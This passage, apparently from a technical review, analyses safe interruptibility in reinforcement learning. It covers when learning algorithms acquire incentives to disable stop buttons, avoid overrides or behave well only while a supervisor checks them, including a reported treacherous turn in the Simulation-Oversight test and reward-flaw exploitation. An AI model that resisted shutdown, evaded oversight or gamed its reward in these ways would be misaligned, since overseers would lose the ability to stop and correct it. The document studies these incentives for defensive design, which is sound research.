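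Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has specified a correct reward for the task. If the operator forgot to penalise falling, the learner would value the step over the cliff edge as if the stop did not exist, and it would keep walking up to the edge for as long as someone was there to stop it. An ordinary Sarsa learner might learn from the stops to stay away from the cliff. Safe interruptibility removes that kind of learning by design, so stops cannot lastingly correct the behaviour that a faulty reward produces.

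Even with a correct reward, it would be useful for an agent to learn from some stops. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people switch off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. It should bring its work to a state where the pause does little harm, but an agent that acts as if no pause were coming has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

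The guarantee also concerns only the end of learning, so an agent that satisfies it can disable its button for a very long time before it stops doing so. In the gate example, suppose Q-learning already values Disable at 9, starts with an estimate of 0 for Go, and moves each estimate a tenth of the way to its target. The estimate for Go passes 9 only after 22 updates. Only runs that get through the gate contribute these updates, so they take 44 arrivals at the gate on average if half the runs meet a stop, and 2,200 if 99% do. Until then Disable has the higher estimate, and an agent that follows its estimates seldom reaches the gate with the button still working, so it gathers the updates slowly.

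### Stops that the agent experiences as part of the world

A tabular Q-learning agent has learned to disable a stop button in practice. In Riedl and Harrison's grid, each press of the button moved the agent away from its target cell in a random direction. When the button was pressed during training, not just afterwards, the agent learned to leave its work, disable the button and come back. It earned 9,945 points per trial, 22 fewer than it could earn with no stops.

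This does not contradict the theorem, because the experiment differs from Orseau and Armstrong's scheme in at least one way and perhaps two. Every press took effect, so the agent never learned what staying on the target would earn while the button was down. The learner may also have recorded the forced moves as results of the agent's own choices. For example, if the agent chose to stay and the operator dragged it two cells to the left, the learner would record that staying led there. The dragging would then be part of P, and Q-learning would have no way to ignore it.

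The same applies when a stop ends the episode. There is then no next state with a Go action whose value could replace the missing reward. The target after a stopped Direct run is 0 for both Q-learning and Sarsa, and both settle at 5.

In an online notebook, Richard Möhn tested stops of this kind on cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. An episode ended with a reward of 0 whenever the cart went more than 1.0 units to the right. Over at least 156 training rounds of 200 episodes, the stops moved the average position of a Q-learning cart from −0.07 to −0.16. They moved the average for a cart trained with Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that passes credit back over several steps at once, from −0.06 to −0.12. Both shifts are away from the stop, and Q-learning's is larger, but they are small compared with the spread of positions, about 0.4 units. Möhn says he ended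 up with more questions than answers. The experiment is weak evidence of avoidance, but it gives no sign that Q-learning ignores a stop that ends the episode.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) also notes that a stop ends the episode in its off-switch test but not in the grid of Leike and colleagues. Some of the paper's agents, which were penalized for side effects, disabled the switch in the paper's test.

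### From tables to networks

The theorem for Q-learning assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Larger systems use a neural network, in which one set of weights produces all the estimates. Improving the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others, so the network fits the most frequent states in its data most closely, and interruptions change which states are most frequent.

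Suppose a small network gives the action Proceed the same estimated value in two similar states, X and Y. The true value of Proceed is 10 in X and 4 in Y, and another action is worth 8 in both. If the log contains X and Y equally often, the best single estimate for Proceed is 7, and the agent picks the other action. Now suppose stops usually interrupt the agent on its way to Y, so that X appears ten times as often as Y. The best estimate becomes (10 · 10 + 4)/11, or about 9.5, and the agent proceeds in both states. Every target is correct in both cases, so the stops changed the agent's behaviour just by changing the mix of states. This could not happen if X and Y had separate estimates.

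Leike and colleagues describe a core of the problem as the gap between the data an agent sees with interruptions and the data it would have seen without them. The gap is large in their off-switch grid. A frozen run spends at least 92 of its 100 steps stuck on the tile, so if half the direct runs freeze, stuck steps make up at least 85% of the log.

Rainbow, the agent that left the button alone in that grid, is an extension of Q-learning with a neural network. It coped with this imbalance, though several features of the test made that easier:

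- The network had two hidden layers of 100 units and the grid had at most 10 by 10 cells, so the network could probably keep the states apart almost as well as a table.
- The tile froze the agent half the time throughout training. Since θ never approached 1, the agent had plenty of chances to learn what lay beyond the tile.
- Rainbow stored its latest 10,000 steps and trained more often on those with large errors, which may have reduced the weight of all the identical stuck steps.

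Leike and colleagues also had to configure Rainbow to meet the theorem's conditions. Agents of this type often learn from targets that include several steps of rewards, but the researchers limited Rainbow to one step because longer targets would have made it partly on-policy. They also made it update the action the tile forced, "up", rather than the "left" it had proposed. Although the environment has no discounting, they trained both Rainbow and the comparison agent, A2C, with a discount factor of 0.99 to keep the value estimates from diverging, a danger the tabular proof rules out. After a million steps, the result matched the prediction of Orseau and Armstrong's theory. A2C adjusts its policy directly towards higher returns, and Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all such policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

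Langlois and Everitt later repeated the off-switch test with tabular algorithms, training each one 15 times for 100 million steps. Q-learning and their equivalent of Safe Sarsa mostly left the button alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled the switch, as did an evolution strategy, which tries many policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. Towards the end of training, the Safe Sarsa runs became more likely to disable the switch. Langlois and Everitt attributed this to a fixed learning rate and saw individual runs flip between the two routes. The theorem requires learning rates that shrink over time, so even this small test did not fully meet its conditions.

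Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 comparison with newer deep reinforcement learning agents. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models of up to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on four of the gridworlds, but not the off-switch grid. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained deep agents in grids with shutdown buttons in 2026, but they used a special reward for indifference to the length of a run. This leaves open whether a large network trained by Q-learning on an ordinary reward would ignore its stops. Other work, such as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends the definition to several agents that learn side by side.

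## Algorithms that ignore modified actions, and what the log must record

Orseau and Armstrong's proofs cover a stop that hands control to another policy with some probability, whatever the agent was planning to do. But some overrides depend on the agent's plan. For example, a car's safety system may brake only when the controller steers towards the verge, or an overseer may test a policy in simulation before letting it run. Langlois and Everitt built a model that also covers these cases and used it to determine which algorithms would learn to bypass an override.

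Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Langlois and Everitt's Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds one part. At each step the agent submits its whole policy π instead of a single action, and a separate function

P_A(a | π, s)

gives the probability that action a takes place in state s. If nobody interferes, P_A(a | π, s) is just π(a | s). Orseau and Armstrong's mixture of the agent's policy and an interruption policy is another special case. Because P_A takes the entire policy as its input, it can also represent an overseer who inspects the inside of a neural network before letting it act, a worn motor that no longer performs some movements, or the errors that creep in when engineers compress a network to fit on a small chip.

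Langlois and Everitt call π the "virtual policy" and use "empirical policy" for the distribution of actions that actually take place. In their model, the learner observes only the action that took place.

### Two ways round an override

An agent can steer its environment towards states where overrides reduce its reward less, for example by disabling an off switch or hiding from its overseer. Langlois and Everitt say that a learning algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that do this.

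An agent can also have an adversarial policy incentive, which is an incentive to shape its own policy so that the override has less effect at the current step. For example, it might avoid proposing actions that trigger a constraint, or its network might come to look harmless to the overseer who inspects it. When the override is a stop, both kinds of incentive are stop-avoiding incentives.

To find which objectives create these incentives, Langlois and Everitt draw the causal structure each objective optimises. The agent can gain by responding to the override only if P_A and the policy both affect the same reward. If the two effects meet before the policy has changed any state, the agent can gain by shaping its policy. If the policy's effect passes through a state first, the agent can gain by steering that state.

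### Four objectives

The paper compares four objectives that lead to the same policies in an ordinary Markov decision process but to different policies once someone modifies the actions.

Reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest return, overrides included:

max over π of E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … | π, P_A ]

Evolution strategies optimize this objective, which creates both incentives. Although they can get stuck at a local optimum, they still count any effect of the override as part of the policy's performance.

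Bellman optimality is the equation that Q-learning's estimates satisfy in the limit:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

P_A doesn't appear, so the solution is still the policy that would be best without overrides, and Q-learning has neither incentive. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result to overrides that depend on the policy.

The other two objectives use the value of the agent's current policy. They share one equation,

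Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

and both require the policy to choose the action with the highest Q. They differ in where the successor action a′ comes from. The virtual policy value draws it from the agent's own policy, π(· | s′). P_A is again absent, and the solution is the same as for Bellman optimality. The algorithm that converges to it is Virtual Sarsa, which Orseau and Armstrong called Safe Sarsa.

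In the empirical policy value, a′ is drawn from P_A(· | π, s′), so it is the action actually executed. Ordinary Sarsa uses this value, and Langlois and Everitt call it Empirical Sarsa. Its values include the effects of future overrides, which gives the agent a reason to avoid them. But the agent chooses its current action as if that action would be executed, so it has a state incentive and no policy incentive.

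| Objective | Successor action | Algorithm | Steers the state? | Shapes its own policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | None, since it compares whole returns | Evolution strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | The one with the highest estimate | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | A draw from the agent's own policy | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | The one that takes place | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

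### The successor action decides

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between their two agents to one learning off-policy and the other on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but still ends up with the same values as Q-learning.

Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorem shows why. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa use the same update and differ only in the rule for choosing a′. The theorem covers any such rule that converges over time. If the matching equation has a solution, the estimates converge to it under the same conditions on exploration and learning rates as before. The rule for a′ therefore determines the limit, while the policy that gathers the data matters for exploration.

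Off-policy learners do not always ignore overrides. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a safety filter, which adjusts unsafe actions, with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that trains a policy network and a value network together. For each value target, the learner draws the next action from its current policy, passes it through the filter and uses the value of the filtered action, so its values include the effect of every future adjustment.

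Even Q-learning can lose the property if its target changes slightly. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes a version in which the maximum covers only the actions that a safety check permits in the next state. If a stop at the gate leaves Wait as the only permitted action, the target for Direct is 10 in half the runs and 0 in the other half, so this version of Q-learning values Direct at 5, as ordinary Sarsa does.

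### When no policy satisfies the empirical objective

The theorem guarantees convergence for Empirical Sarsa only if the algorithm's objective has a solution, and sometimes it has none. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2, whatever the agent does later. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The override forces action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty.

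No sensible policy here would choose action 2, so let q be the probability of action 3 and 1 − q the probability of action 1. If q is below 1, the override never happens, and the value of action 3 satisfies

Q₃ = 1 + 0.9 · ( (1 − q) · 2 + q · Q₃ )

which gives Q₃ = (2.8 − 1.8q) / (1 − 0.9q). This is 2.8 when q = 0, rises towards 10 as q approaches 1, and always exceeds the 2 from action 1. The agent should therefore choose action 3 every time. But then the override forces action 2 at the next step, the value of action 3 drops to 1 − 0.9 · 2 = −0.8, and the agent should switch to action 1. No policy is the best choice according to its own values. (The published proof contains slips in the algebra, but the conclusion survives once they are corrected.)

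This can't happen in the gate example, because the probability of a stop there doesn't depend on the policy. It can happen when the overseer reacts to what the agent has become likely to do, as a watchful human would.

### What the agents learned

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in the Simulation-Oversight environment. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real), but one time in ten it ends up in the other place. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in Sim and 2 in Real, exploiting the flaw gives 1 in Sim and 3 in Real, and aborting gives −3 in both.

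When the agent enters Real, a supervisor runs its policy in Sim. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the agent in Real to abort. The override in Real therefore depends on what the policy would do in a different state.

They trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The averages in the last column follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten chance of ending up in the other place.

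| Algorithm | First choice | In Sim | In Real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned the policy that would earn the most without a supervisor, 2.8 per episode. With the supervisor present, they had to abort whenever they entered Real. Empirical Sarsa learned that entering Real leads to an abort, so it chose Sim. It had no incentive to avoid the override by changing what it did in Sim, even though an agent that chose Real and completed the task properly in both places would have averaged 1.8.

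The evolution strategy needed far more training data than the other algorithms, but it found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw when run in reality. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a kind of treacherous turn, in which an agent cooperates while someone is checking it and stops once the stakes are higher.

They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite earning the least, because their constant aborts make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. This is a good argument as far as detection goes, but only the supervisor keeps these agents from exploiting the flaw, and they would exploit it in Real as soon as the supervisor left.

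Another test isolates the policy incentive by giving the agent no state to influence. The agent chooses among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the override favours whichever options the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best option and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy proposed the worst option 65% of the time and the best only 2% of the time, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, did worst at −0.54, and Langlois and Everitt left explaining its behaviour precisely to later work.

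### Two gridworlds with opposite right answers

Langlois and Everitt paired their off-switch test with Whisky-Gold, another gridworld by Leike and colleagues. On its way to a goal, the agent can collect a small reward by stepping onto a cell with a bottle of whisky. After that, a random action often replaces the one it chooses, so reaching the goal takes longer, and a sensible agent would walk around the bottle.

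Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid from 6 by 3 cells to 4 by 2 to speed up training. Random wandering lowers the reward less in a small grid, so they biased the random moves away from the goal. A drunk agent made one of these moves instead of its chosen action 90% of the time. They trained each algorithm in 15 runs of 100 million steps, as in the off-switch test, though the paper's appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps for both tests.

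Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which had left the off switch alone, drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy, which had disabled the switch, avoided the whisky. Each algorithm passed one test and failed the other because a supervisor's override and self-inflicted drunkenness look alike to the learner. In both cases, something other than its policy selects the action. A learner that ignores the supervisor's interference therefore also ignores the damage it does to itself by drinking.

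The designer wants different behavior in the two tests. The agent should value its actions as if the supervisor would not intervene, but it should account for the whisky, which makes it less capable. An algorithm can't infer this difference from the executed actions alone, so the designer has to specify it. Langlois and Everitt suggest a way to do this through what the agent observes.

### Proposed and executed actions in the log

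If the learner records the action it proposed instead of the one executed, it treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment. In the log, a drunk agent that chooses to go right often moves left. Q-learning would learn that moves are unreliable after drinking, and would avoid the whisky. Langlois and Everitt describe this remedy but don't test it.

The same change would undo Q-learning's indifference to stops. Take the version of the gate example in which the gate is its own state, with Go worth 10 and Wait worth 0. In a stopped run the agent proposes Go, the stop forces Wait, and the reward is 0. The log can record this step in two ways:

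- With the executed action, the entry is "at the gate, Wait, reward 0". Every entry for Go comes from a run that continued, so Q-learning values both Go and Direct at 10, as before.
- With the proposed action, the entry is "at the gate, Go, reward 0". Half the entries for Go now show 10 and half show 0, so Go is worth 5. Q-learning credits Direct with 5.

The disable action is worth 9, so whether Q-learning switches the button off depends on a single field in the log. It therefore mattered that Leike and colleagues had Rainbow record the move that the interruption tile forced.

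Recording the executed action is still not enough. The log determines which action's value an update changes, but the update also needs a successor action to supply the value of the next state. The table gives the resulting value of Direct for an agent that always proposes Go at the gate.

| Action that receives the credit | Successor: the agent's own choice | Successor: the executed action |
|---|---|---|
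| Executed | 10 | 5 |
| Proposed | 5 | 2.5 |

Only one combination agrees with the do-objective. The value of 2.5 comes from counting the stop twice. The stop first lowers the value of Go to 5, and then half the targets for Direct use the value of Wait, which is 0.

The two 5s correspond to two designs for safety filters that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares. One treats the filter as part of the environment and trains the value network on the proposed action. The other treats it as part of the policy and trains on the executed action, with the successor action also passed through the filter. Markgraf and colleagues prove that under mild assumptions the best achievable values are the same in both designs, so switching from the first to the second would not make the agent indifferent to overrides.

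*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the value network on the executed action because otherwise it "assigns outcomes to actions that were never actually applied". The advice is sound for deciding which action gets the credit, but it does not specify which successor action to use.

Some algorithms learn values for states but not for actions. For a common type of these, which includes A2C, Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs produce identical updates at every step, provided that both adjust the probability of the proposed action. Algorithms of this type therefore account for the override under either design.

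### Using both actions

The safest log contains the state, the proposed and executed actions, the reward, the next state and the reason for any change to the action. The Koopman filter's log stores both actions but not the reason. If a log had all these fields, a designer could use one Q-learner for both gridworlds. It would credit the executed action when a supervisor intervened and the proposed action when the whisky changed the action.

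This works for the whisky because the replacement depends only on the current state and the action the agent proposes there. Langlois and Everitt note that more general overrides can't be turned into transitions in this way. In Simulation-Oversight, what happens after the agent proposes Exploit in Real depends on what its policy would do in Sim, so no fixed probability describes the result. If Q-learning recorded its proposed actions in this environment, it would still exploit in Sim, because exploiting earns more there. Almost every action in Real would then end in an abort, so Q-learning would choose Sim, as Empirical Sarsa does.

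The log also needs to record the executed action under a label the learner can use. The agent could step back from a cliff by itself, but it can't choose to have an operator carry it to a charging station. A designer can log being carried under a separate label, as long as Q-learning excludes that label when choosing the highest-valued next action. Otherwise, if being carried to the charger had a value of 12, Q-learning would credit Direct with 12 for a move the agent can't make.

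### Why safety shields usually log the proposal

The largest body of experiments on what to log comes from safety shields, which are programs that check each proposed action before the agent takes it. Krasowski and colleagues write the check as a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if the shield can verify that the action is safe and 0 otherwise. In the simplest type, the shield replaces an action that fails the check with either a random safe action or the output of a backup controller. Another type, called projection, substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one.

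Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record a step with a modified action for training. All four use the reward and next state that followed from the executed action.

1. The naive record credits the proposed action.
2. The adaption penalty also credits the proposed action, but subtracts a penalty whenever the shield steps in.
3. The safe-action record credits the executed action.
4. The last option trains on both the penalty record and the safe-action record.

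The survey lists 17 general methods that replace or project actions. Two used the safe-action record, five used the naive one, and six added a penalty. The other four used a special algorithm, applied the shield only after training, or had no record type listed. Most shield designers have thus made the override part of the environment.

Krasowski and colleagues then compared the records on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. In the drone task, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both types of shield. Crediting the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, which tends to change actions more.

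Training on executed actions hurt PPO most. PPO is a widely used on-policy algorithm, so it assumes its data comes from its current policy. In the pendulum task with projection, the version of PPO with a fixed set of actions averaged −0.52 when it trained on executed actions, and the shield intervened on 28% of steps. When it trained on proposed actions, it averaged −0.15 and the shield intervened on 3% of steps. Two off-policy algorithms, TD3 and DQN, averaged −0.07 whether they trained on executed or proposed actions. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and training on the executed action only with off-policy methods.

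With a stop button, this recommendation increases the agent's incentive to disable the button. Suppose the log credits the proposed action and each stop carries a further penalty of 2. Direct's value then falls from 5 to 4, while Disable's stays at 9. Shield researchers count a lower intervention rate as a success, but with a human overseer, the rate also falls if the agent learns to block the way to the button.

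These experiments also can't show whether an agent would learn to avoid being stopped. The agents had no way to disable the shield, and the tasks gave them little reason to try. Markgraf and colleagues point out that in their drone task, the drone's target hover point is itself safe, so the best action is often a safe one. An agent that ignored the shield could therefore behave much like one that had learned to avoid it. A test for stop-avoidance needs a task like the gate example, where the two kinds of agent choose different actions.

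Later work on shields mostly keeps the same aim. *FAITH* (2026) trains a controller with PPO, using the probabilities of the proposed actions and the returns from filtered runs, and presents the policy's ability to adapt to interventions as an advantage. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) passes every action through the filter during training, so the policy learns what works best with the filter in place. The paper calls this policy "agnostic" to its filter, which doesn't mean that the policy ignores overrides.

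*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) criticizes hard overrides for making the executed action independent of the policy, because the agent then learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. A designer pursuing the do-objective would want that result, because the goal is an agent that places no value on whether the override happens. A shield designer wants the agent to learn from the override that its proposal was bad, so the two disagree about what the log should record.

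### Actions that never reach the log

Crediting the executed action keeps the log correct but leaves gaps in it. At a gate where the stop works in every run, the log never has an entry for Go. Crediting the proposed action would add entries for Go, but they would all show a reward of 0, which is wrong because Go was never executed.

Exploring by picking a random action some fraction of the time, a common scheme, doesn't solve this. Langlois and Everitt note that it no longer guarantees coverage when an override can replace the random action too. Agents in Simulation-Oversight still got enough coverage because they chose at random a tenth of the time, so the supervisor's simulated run did not always exploit the flaw. About one in 15 visits to Real went ahead without an override, which was enough for Q-learning agents to learn that exploiting there earns 3.

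A neural network outputs a number even for an action it was never trained on, by extrapolating from the actions it was trained on. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem for a robot handling a bag. All the training data came from a cautious safety policy, so the value network learned to evaluate that policy's actions well. The data contained few task-oriented actions, such as dragging the bag along the table, which the network would later have to evaluate.

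Q-learning is especially prone to such errors because its target uses the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose the network estimates 14 for Go at a gate where every run has been stopped. Direct then gets credit for 14, and no logged step will correct the estimate. An estimate of 3 would give Direct too little credit, and the agent would disable the button.

Q-learning can use data from any policy, so a human operator could supply the missing entries for Go by driving the machine past the gate a few times, or a simulator could supply them from runs in which the stop has no effect. In either case, Go has to lead to the same rewards and next states as it would for the agent. If the stop ends the episode, the log contains no executed action or next state, so the learner has to get the missing value some other way.

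## Filling in the return that a stop cut off

Most software counts any reward after the end of an episode as zero, so Direct's return is only 5 when a stop ends the run. To bring it back to 10, a designer has to supply the rest of the return, either by predicting it or by letting the run continue somewhere it can do no harm.

### Terminated or truncated

Time limits cause the same problem. A simulated robot that has learned to walk could go on indefinitely, so researchers usually reset it after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this reset from an ending that belongs to the task. If the robot falls over, there is nothing more to earn, and the usual name for this is termination. If the clock runs out, there was more to earn but nobody observed it, which is truncation. Their value target treats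 the two differently:

- after a termination, the target is r
- otherwise, including at a time limit, it is r + γ V(s′)

If the run ends k steps after the action in question, the longer form is

rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏ V(sₜ₊ₖ)

or the rewards up to the cut plus the discounted value estimate of the state where it came.

Whether a time limit counts as termination depends on what the designer wants. Pardo and colleagues trained a one-legged robot to get as far as possible in 300 steps. When the time remaining was part of its input, it learned to throw itself forward at the end. That is good behaviour if the task really lasts 300 steps, but bad if the robot is supposed to keep hopping. Under the do-objective, a stop is like a time limit on the robot that should keep hopping, since it interrupts a task that would have continued. Pardo and colleagues say their target is valid for any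 early ending that the environment did not cause.

The correction makes a large difference in their experiments. In one grid, a goal worth 50 and another worth 20 lay in opposite corners, each move cost 1, and episodes ended after three steps. Q-learning always headed for the nearer goal when it counted the return after the time limit as zero. When it used the value estimate instead, it learned to head for the better one. The hopping robot, trained with the same correction on episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements on simulated walking tasks, and noted that researchers often overlook how they handle time limits or don't document it.

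Gym, a widely used interface between agents and environments, made the mistake easy because it had a single "done" signal for both kinds of ending and put the reason in a separate field. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that many programs never read that field. The newer interface, Gymnasium, has separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals. A designer who wants the do-objective should record a stop as truncated.

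A fixed time limit differs from a stop because the agent usually can't postpone it. A zero at the limit distorts the agent's value estimates, but the agent may have no way to avoid it. Language models, however, can finish before a length limit by writing less. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on training language models to reason, notes that an answer cut off by the limit typically scores 0 even if the full answer would have been correct. In one experiment, the limit cut off about 40% of answers at the start. The score improved at first because fewer answers were cut off, and accuracy on the answers that fit within the limit began to rise only after about 100 training steps. Writing less is harmless, but the model had the same reason to avoid the limit as the agent at the gate has to disable the button.

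### The value at the gate

Let V be the learner's value estimate for the gate. Half the runs that arrive there continue and earn 10. The other half meet a stop, and the rule credits them with V. The estimate settles where it equals the average of its targets:

V = ½ · 10 + ½ · V

The solution is V = 10. Direct leads to the gate and earns nothing on the way, so it is also worth 10. Training therefore favours it over Disable, which is worth 9.

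Using V to estimate V is circular but harmless here, because after a stopped run the target for the gate equals the current estimate and the update changes nothing. Each run that gets through moves the estimate towards 10. At the gate, the rule therefore has the same effect as deleting the stopped step. But the steps that led to the gate stay in the log and still get credit for reaching it, which they would lose if the designer threw away the whole run.

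With a stop probability of p, the equation becomes

V = (1 − p) · 10 + p · V

and subtracting pV from both sides gives (1 − p)V = (1 − p) · 10. For any p below 1, V is still 10, although learning takes longer when few runs get through. If p is 1, the equation says only that V = V. Every number solves it, so the data determine nothing and the estimate stays wherever it began. A learner that starts at 0 will disable the button, and one that starts at 50 will leave it alone, though neither has learned anything about what lies beyond the gate.

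Discounting adds a bookkeeping trap. Suppose the software logs a stop as an extra step in which the agent waits at the gate. The rule then fills in γV instead of V, and the estimate settles at

V = 10(1 − p) / (1 − pγ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 9.90 if half the runs meet a stop, but only 5.03 if 99% do. Disable, still worth 9, has the higher value once stops affect more than about 92% of arrivals. The designer can avoid this by not applying a discount for a step the agent never took. The problem also disappears when γ is 1, which *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) describes as a common setting for language models, chosen so that long answers aren't penalized relative to short ones.

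### Before or after the press

"The state where the stop came" could mean the last state before someone pressed the button or the first state after. The difference matters in the version of the gate example where pressing the button sets off an alarm, because a run that continued with the alarm on would earn 7 instead of 10.

If the learner fills in the missing return with the value from just before the press, it uses V at the quiet gate. Runs that continue from there earn 10, so this value is 10, and Direct is also valued at 10. This matches the no-request objective.

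If the learner fills in the value from just after the press, the state includes the alarm, and every run in the log ends in that state. The stop probability there is 1, so the equation again reduces to V = V. A table therefore keeps its starting value, and a neural network extrapolates from similar-looking states. The learner could learn the correct value of 7 only from runs that continued despite a press. Direct would then get 8.5, its value under the no-effect objective.

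A message that appears in the agent's input only when someone requests a stop is enough to cause this, even if the state after the press contains no alarm.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) discusses a similar choice for an agent that is uncertain about what people want. It first sets the reward for shutting down to the return the agent expects once it has reached the state with the button. The agent may still avoid such states, depending on how much reward it would lose by taking a detour. The paper suggests instead setting the reward to the return the agent could expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

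Some training methods have to use the earlier state because the later one doesn't exist. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) trains language models on unfinished answers, so it needs a value for text the model hasn't written yet. It reuses the value from the previous step, assuming that one more token would not change it much. Doing the same after a stop is useful because it keeps the stop request out of the estimate.

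### The same number as a payment

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed a similar correction before anyone applied this idea to interrupted training. Its example is an AI rigged with explosives, which a person is ready to detonate if the AI turns against people. An AI that prefers to survive would first stop the detonator from being used. Armstrong's solution is to change how the AI scores outcomes so that it values an explosion as much, on average, as no explosion.

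Let X be the event that triggers the explosion. For any history up to X, let U₁ be the average utility of the outcomes in which X happens and U₀ the average of those in which it doesn't. In each outcome where X happens, the AI's utility u becomes

v = u − U₁ + U₀

This is the compensating reward that Carey and Everitt analyse, calculated separately for each history. The AI then gains nothing by making X more or less likely.

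At the gate, X is the stop, U₁ is 0 and U₀ is 10. The correction is 10, the same number that bootstrapping fills in. Both methods fail when the stop is certain. U₀ is an average, and computing it involves dividing by the probability that X doesn't happen, so Armstrong warns that the calculation then becomes 0/0. For bootstrapping, solving the gate equation for V gives 10(1 − p)/(1 − p), which is also 0/0 when p = 1.

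In a later note, Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, describes all such corrections as the value the agent expected before a change minus the value it expects afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke work this out for an override that replaces one action. For Q-learning, the correction is zero, because its target never depended on the replaced action. For Sarsa, the estimate needs an extra

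α γ [ Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′) ]

where a is the action the agent would have taken and a′ the one the override forced. At the gate, the bracket is 10 − 0, which raises Sarsa's target for a stopped run from 0 to 10.

Q-learning needs 0 only if the episode continues after the stop. If the stop ends the episode, the value after the change is 0 for both algorithms, so both need the full 10.

In a single update, it makes no difference whether the 10 enters as a value estimate or as a reward. It can matter when the learner stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly, as many do. If the software recomputes the target each time, it uses the latest value estimate, but if it logged the compensation as a reward, the old number remains. Suppose the learner valued the gate at 2 when the first stops happened. When it trains on those runs, it will keep crediting a stop with 2 until they leave the memory,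 even after the estimate has reached 10. Logging compensation as a reward also makes the logs harder to read, because a stopped run appears to have earned 10 without doing the work.

Either way, the correction applies only to stops that have already happened. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that an agent might foresee its first interruption by reasoning about the world. Changing how the agent learns from past interruptions would not keep it from planning to prevent that first one.

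### Whose value fills the gap

An agent in training doesn't yet act as well as it could. Suppose that at the gate it takes the right action half the time, earning 10, and a wrong one the other half, earning 4. The expected return from the gate is then 7 under its current policy and 10 under the best policy. Either number could stand in for the return that a stop there cut off.

The right choice depends on how the learner values runs that continue. A method that learns the value of its current policy credits them with 7 on average, while Q-learning credits them with 10 because its updates use the value of the best action. The table shows every combination and includes a third action, Provoke, which carries a penalty of 1 and guarantees a stop at the gate.

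| Continued runs count as | Stopped runs count as | Direct | Disable | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 8.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 | 8.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The agent takes the direct route when the value filled in for a stopped run matches the value used for carrying on. If only the stopped runs are given the value of the best policy, being stopped gives a higher return than carrying on, because the rule credits the agent with skill it doesn't have yet. If a Q-learner instead fills in the missing return from a separate estimate of the current policy's value, it learns to disable the button.

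Armstrong and O'Rourke's general definition uses the agent's own estimate of its policy's value, but their proof uses the value of the best policy. The proof concerns an agent that knows how its world works and already maximises its expected reward. That agent belongs in the last row of the table, while a learner usually starts in one of the other rows.

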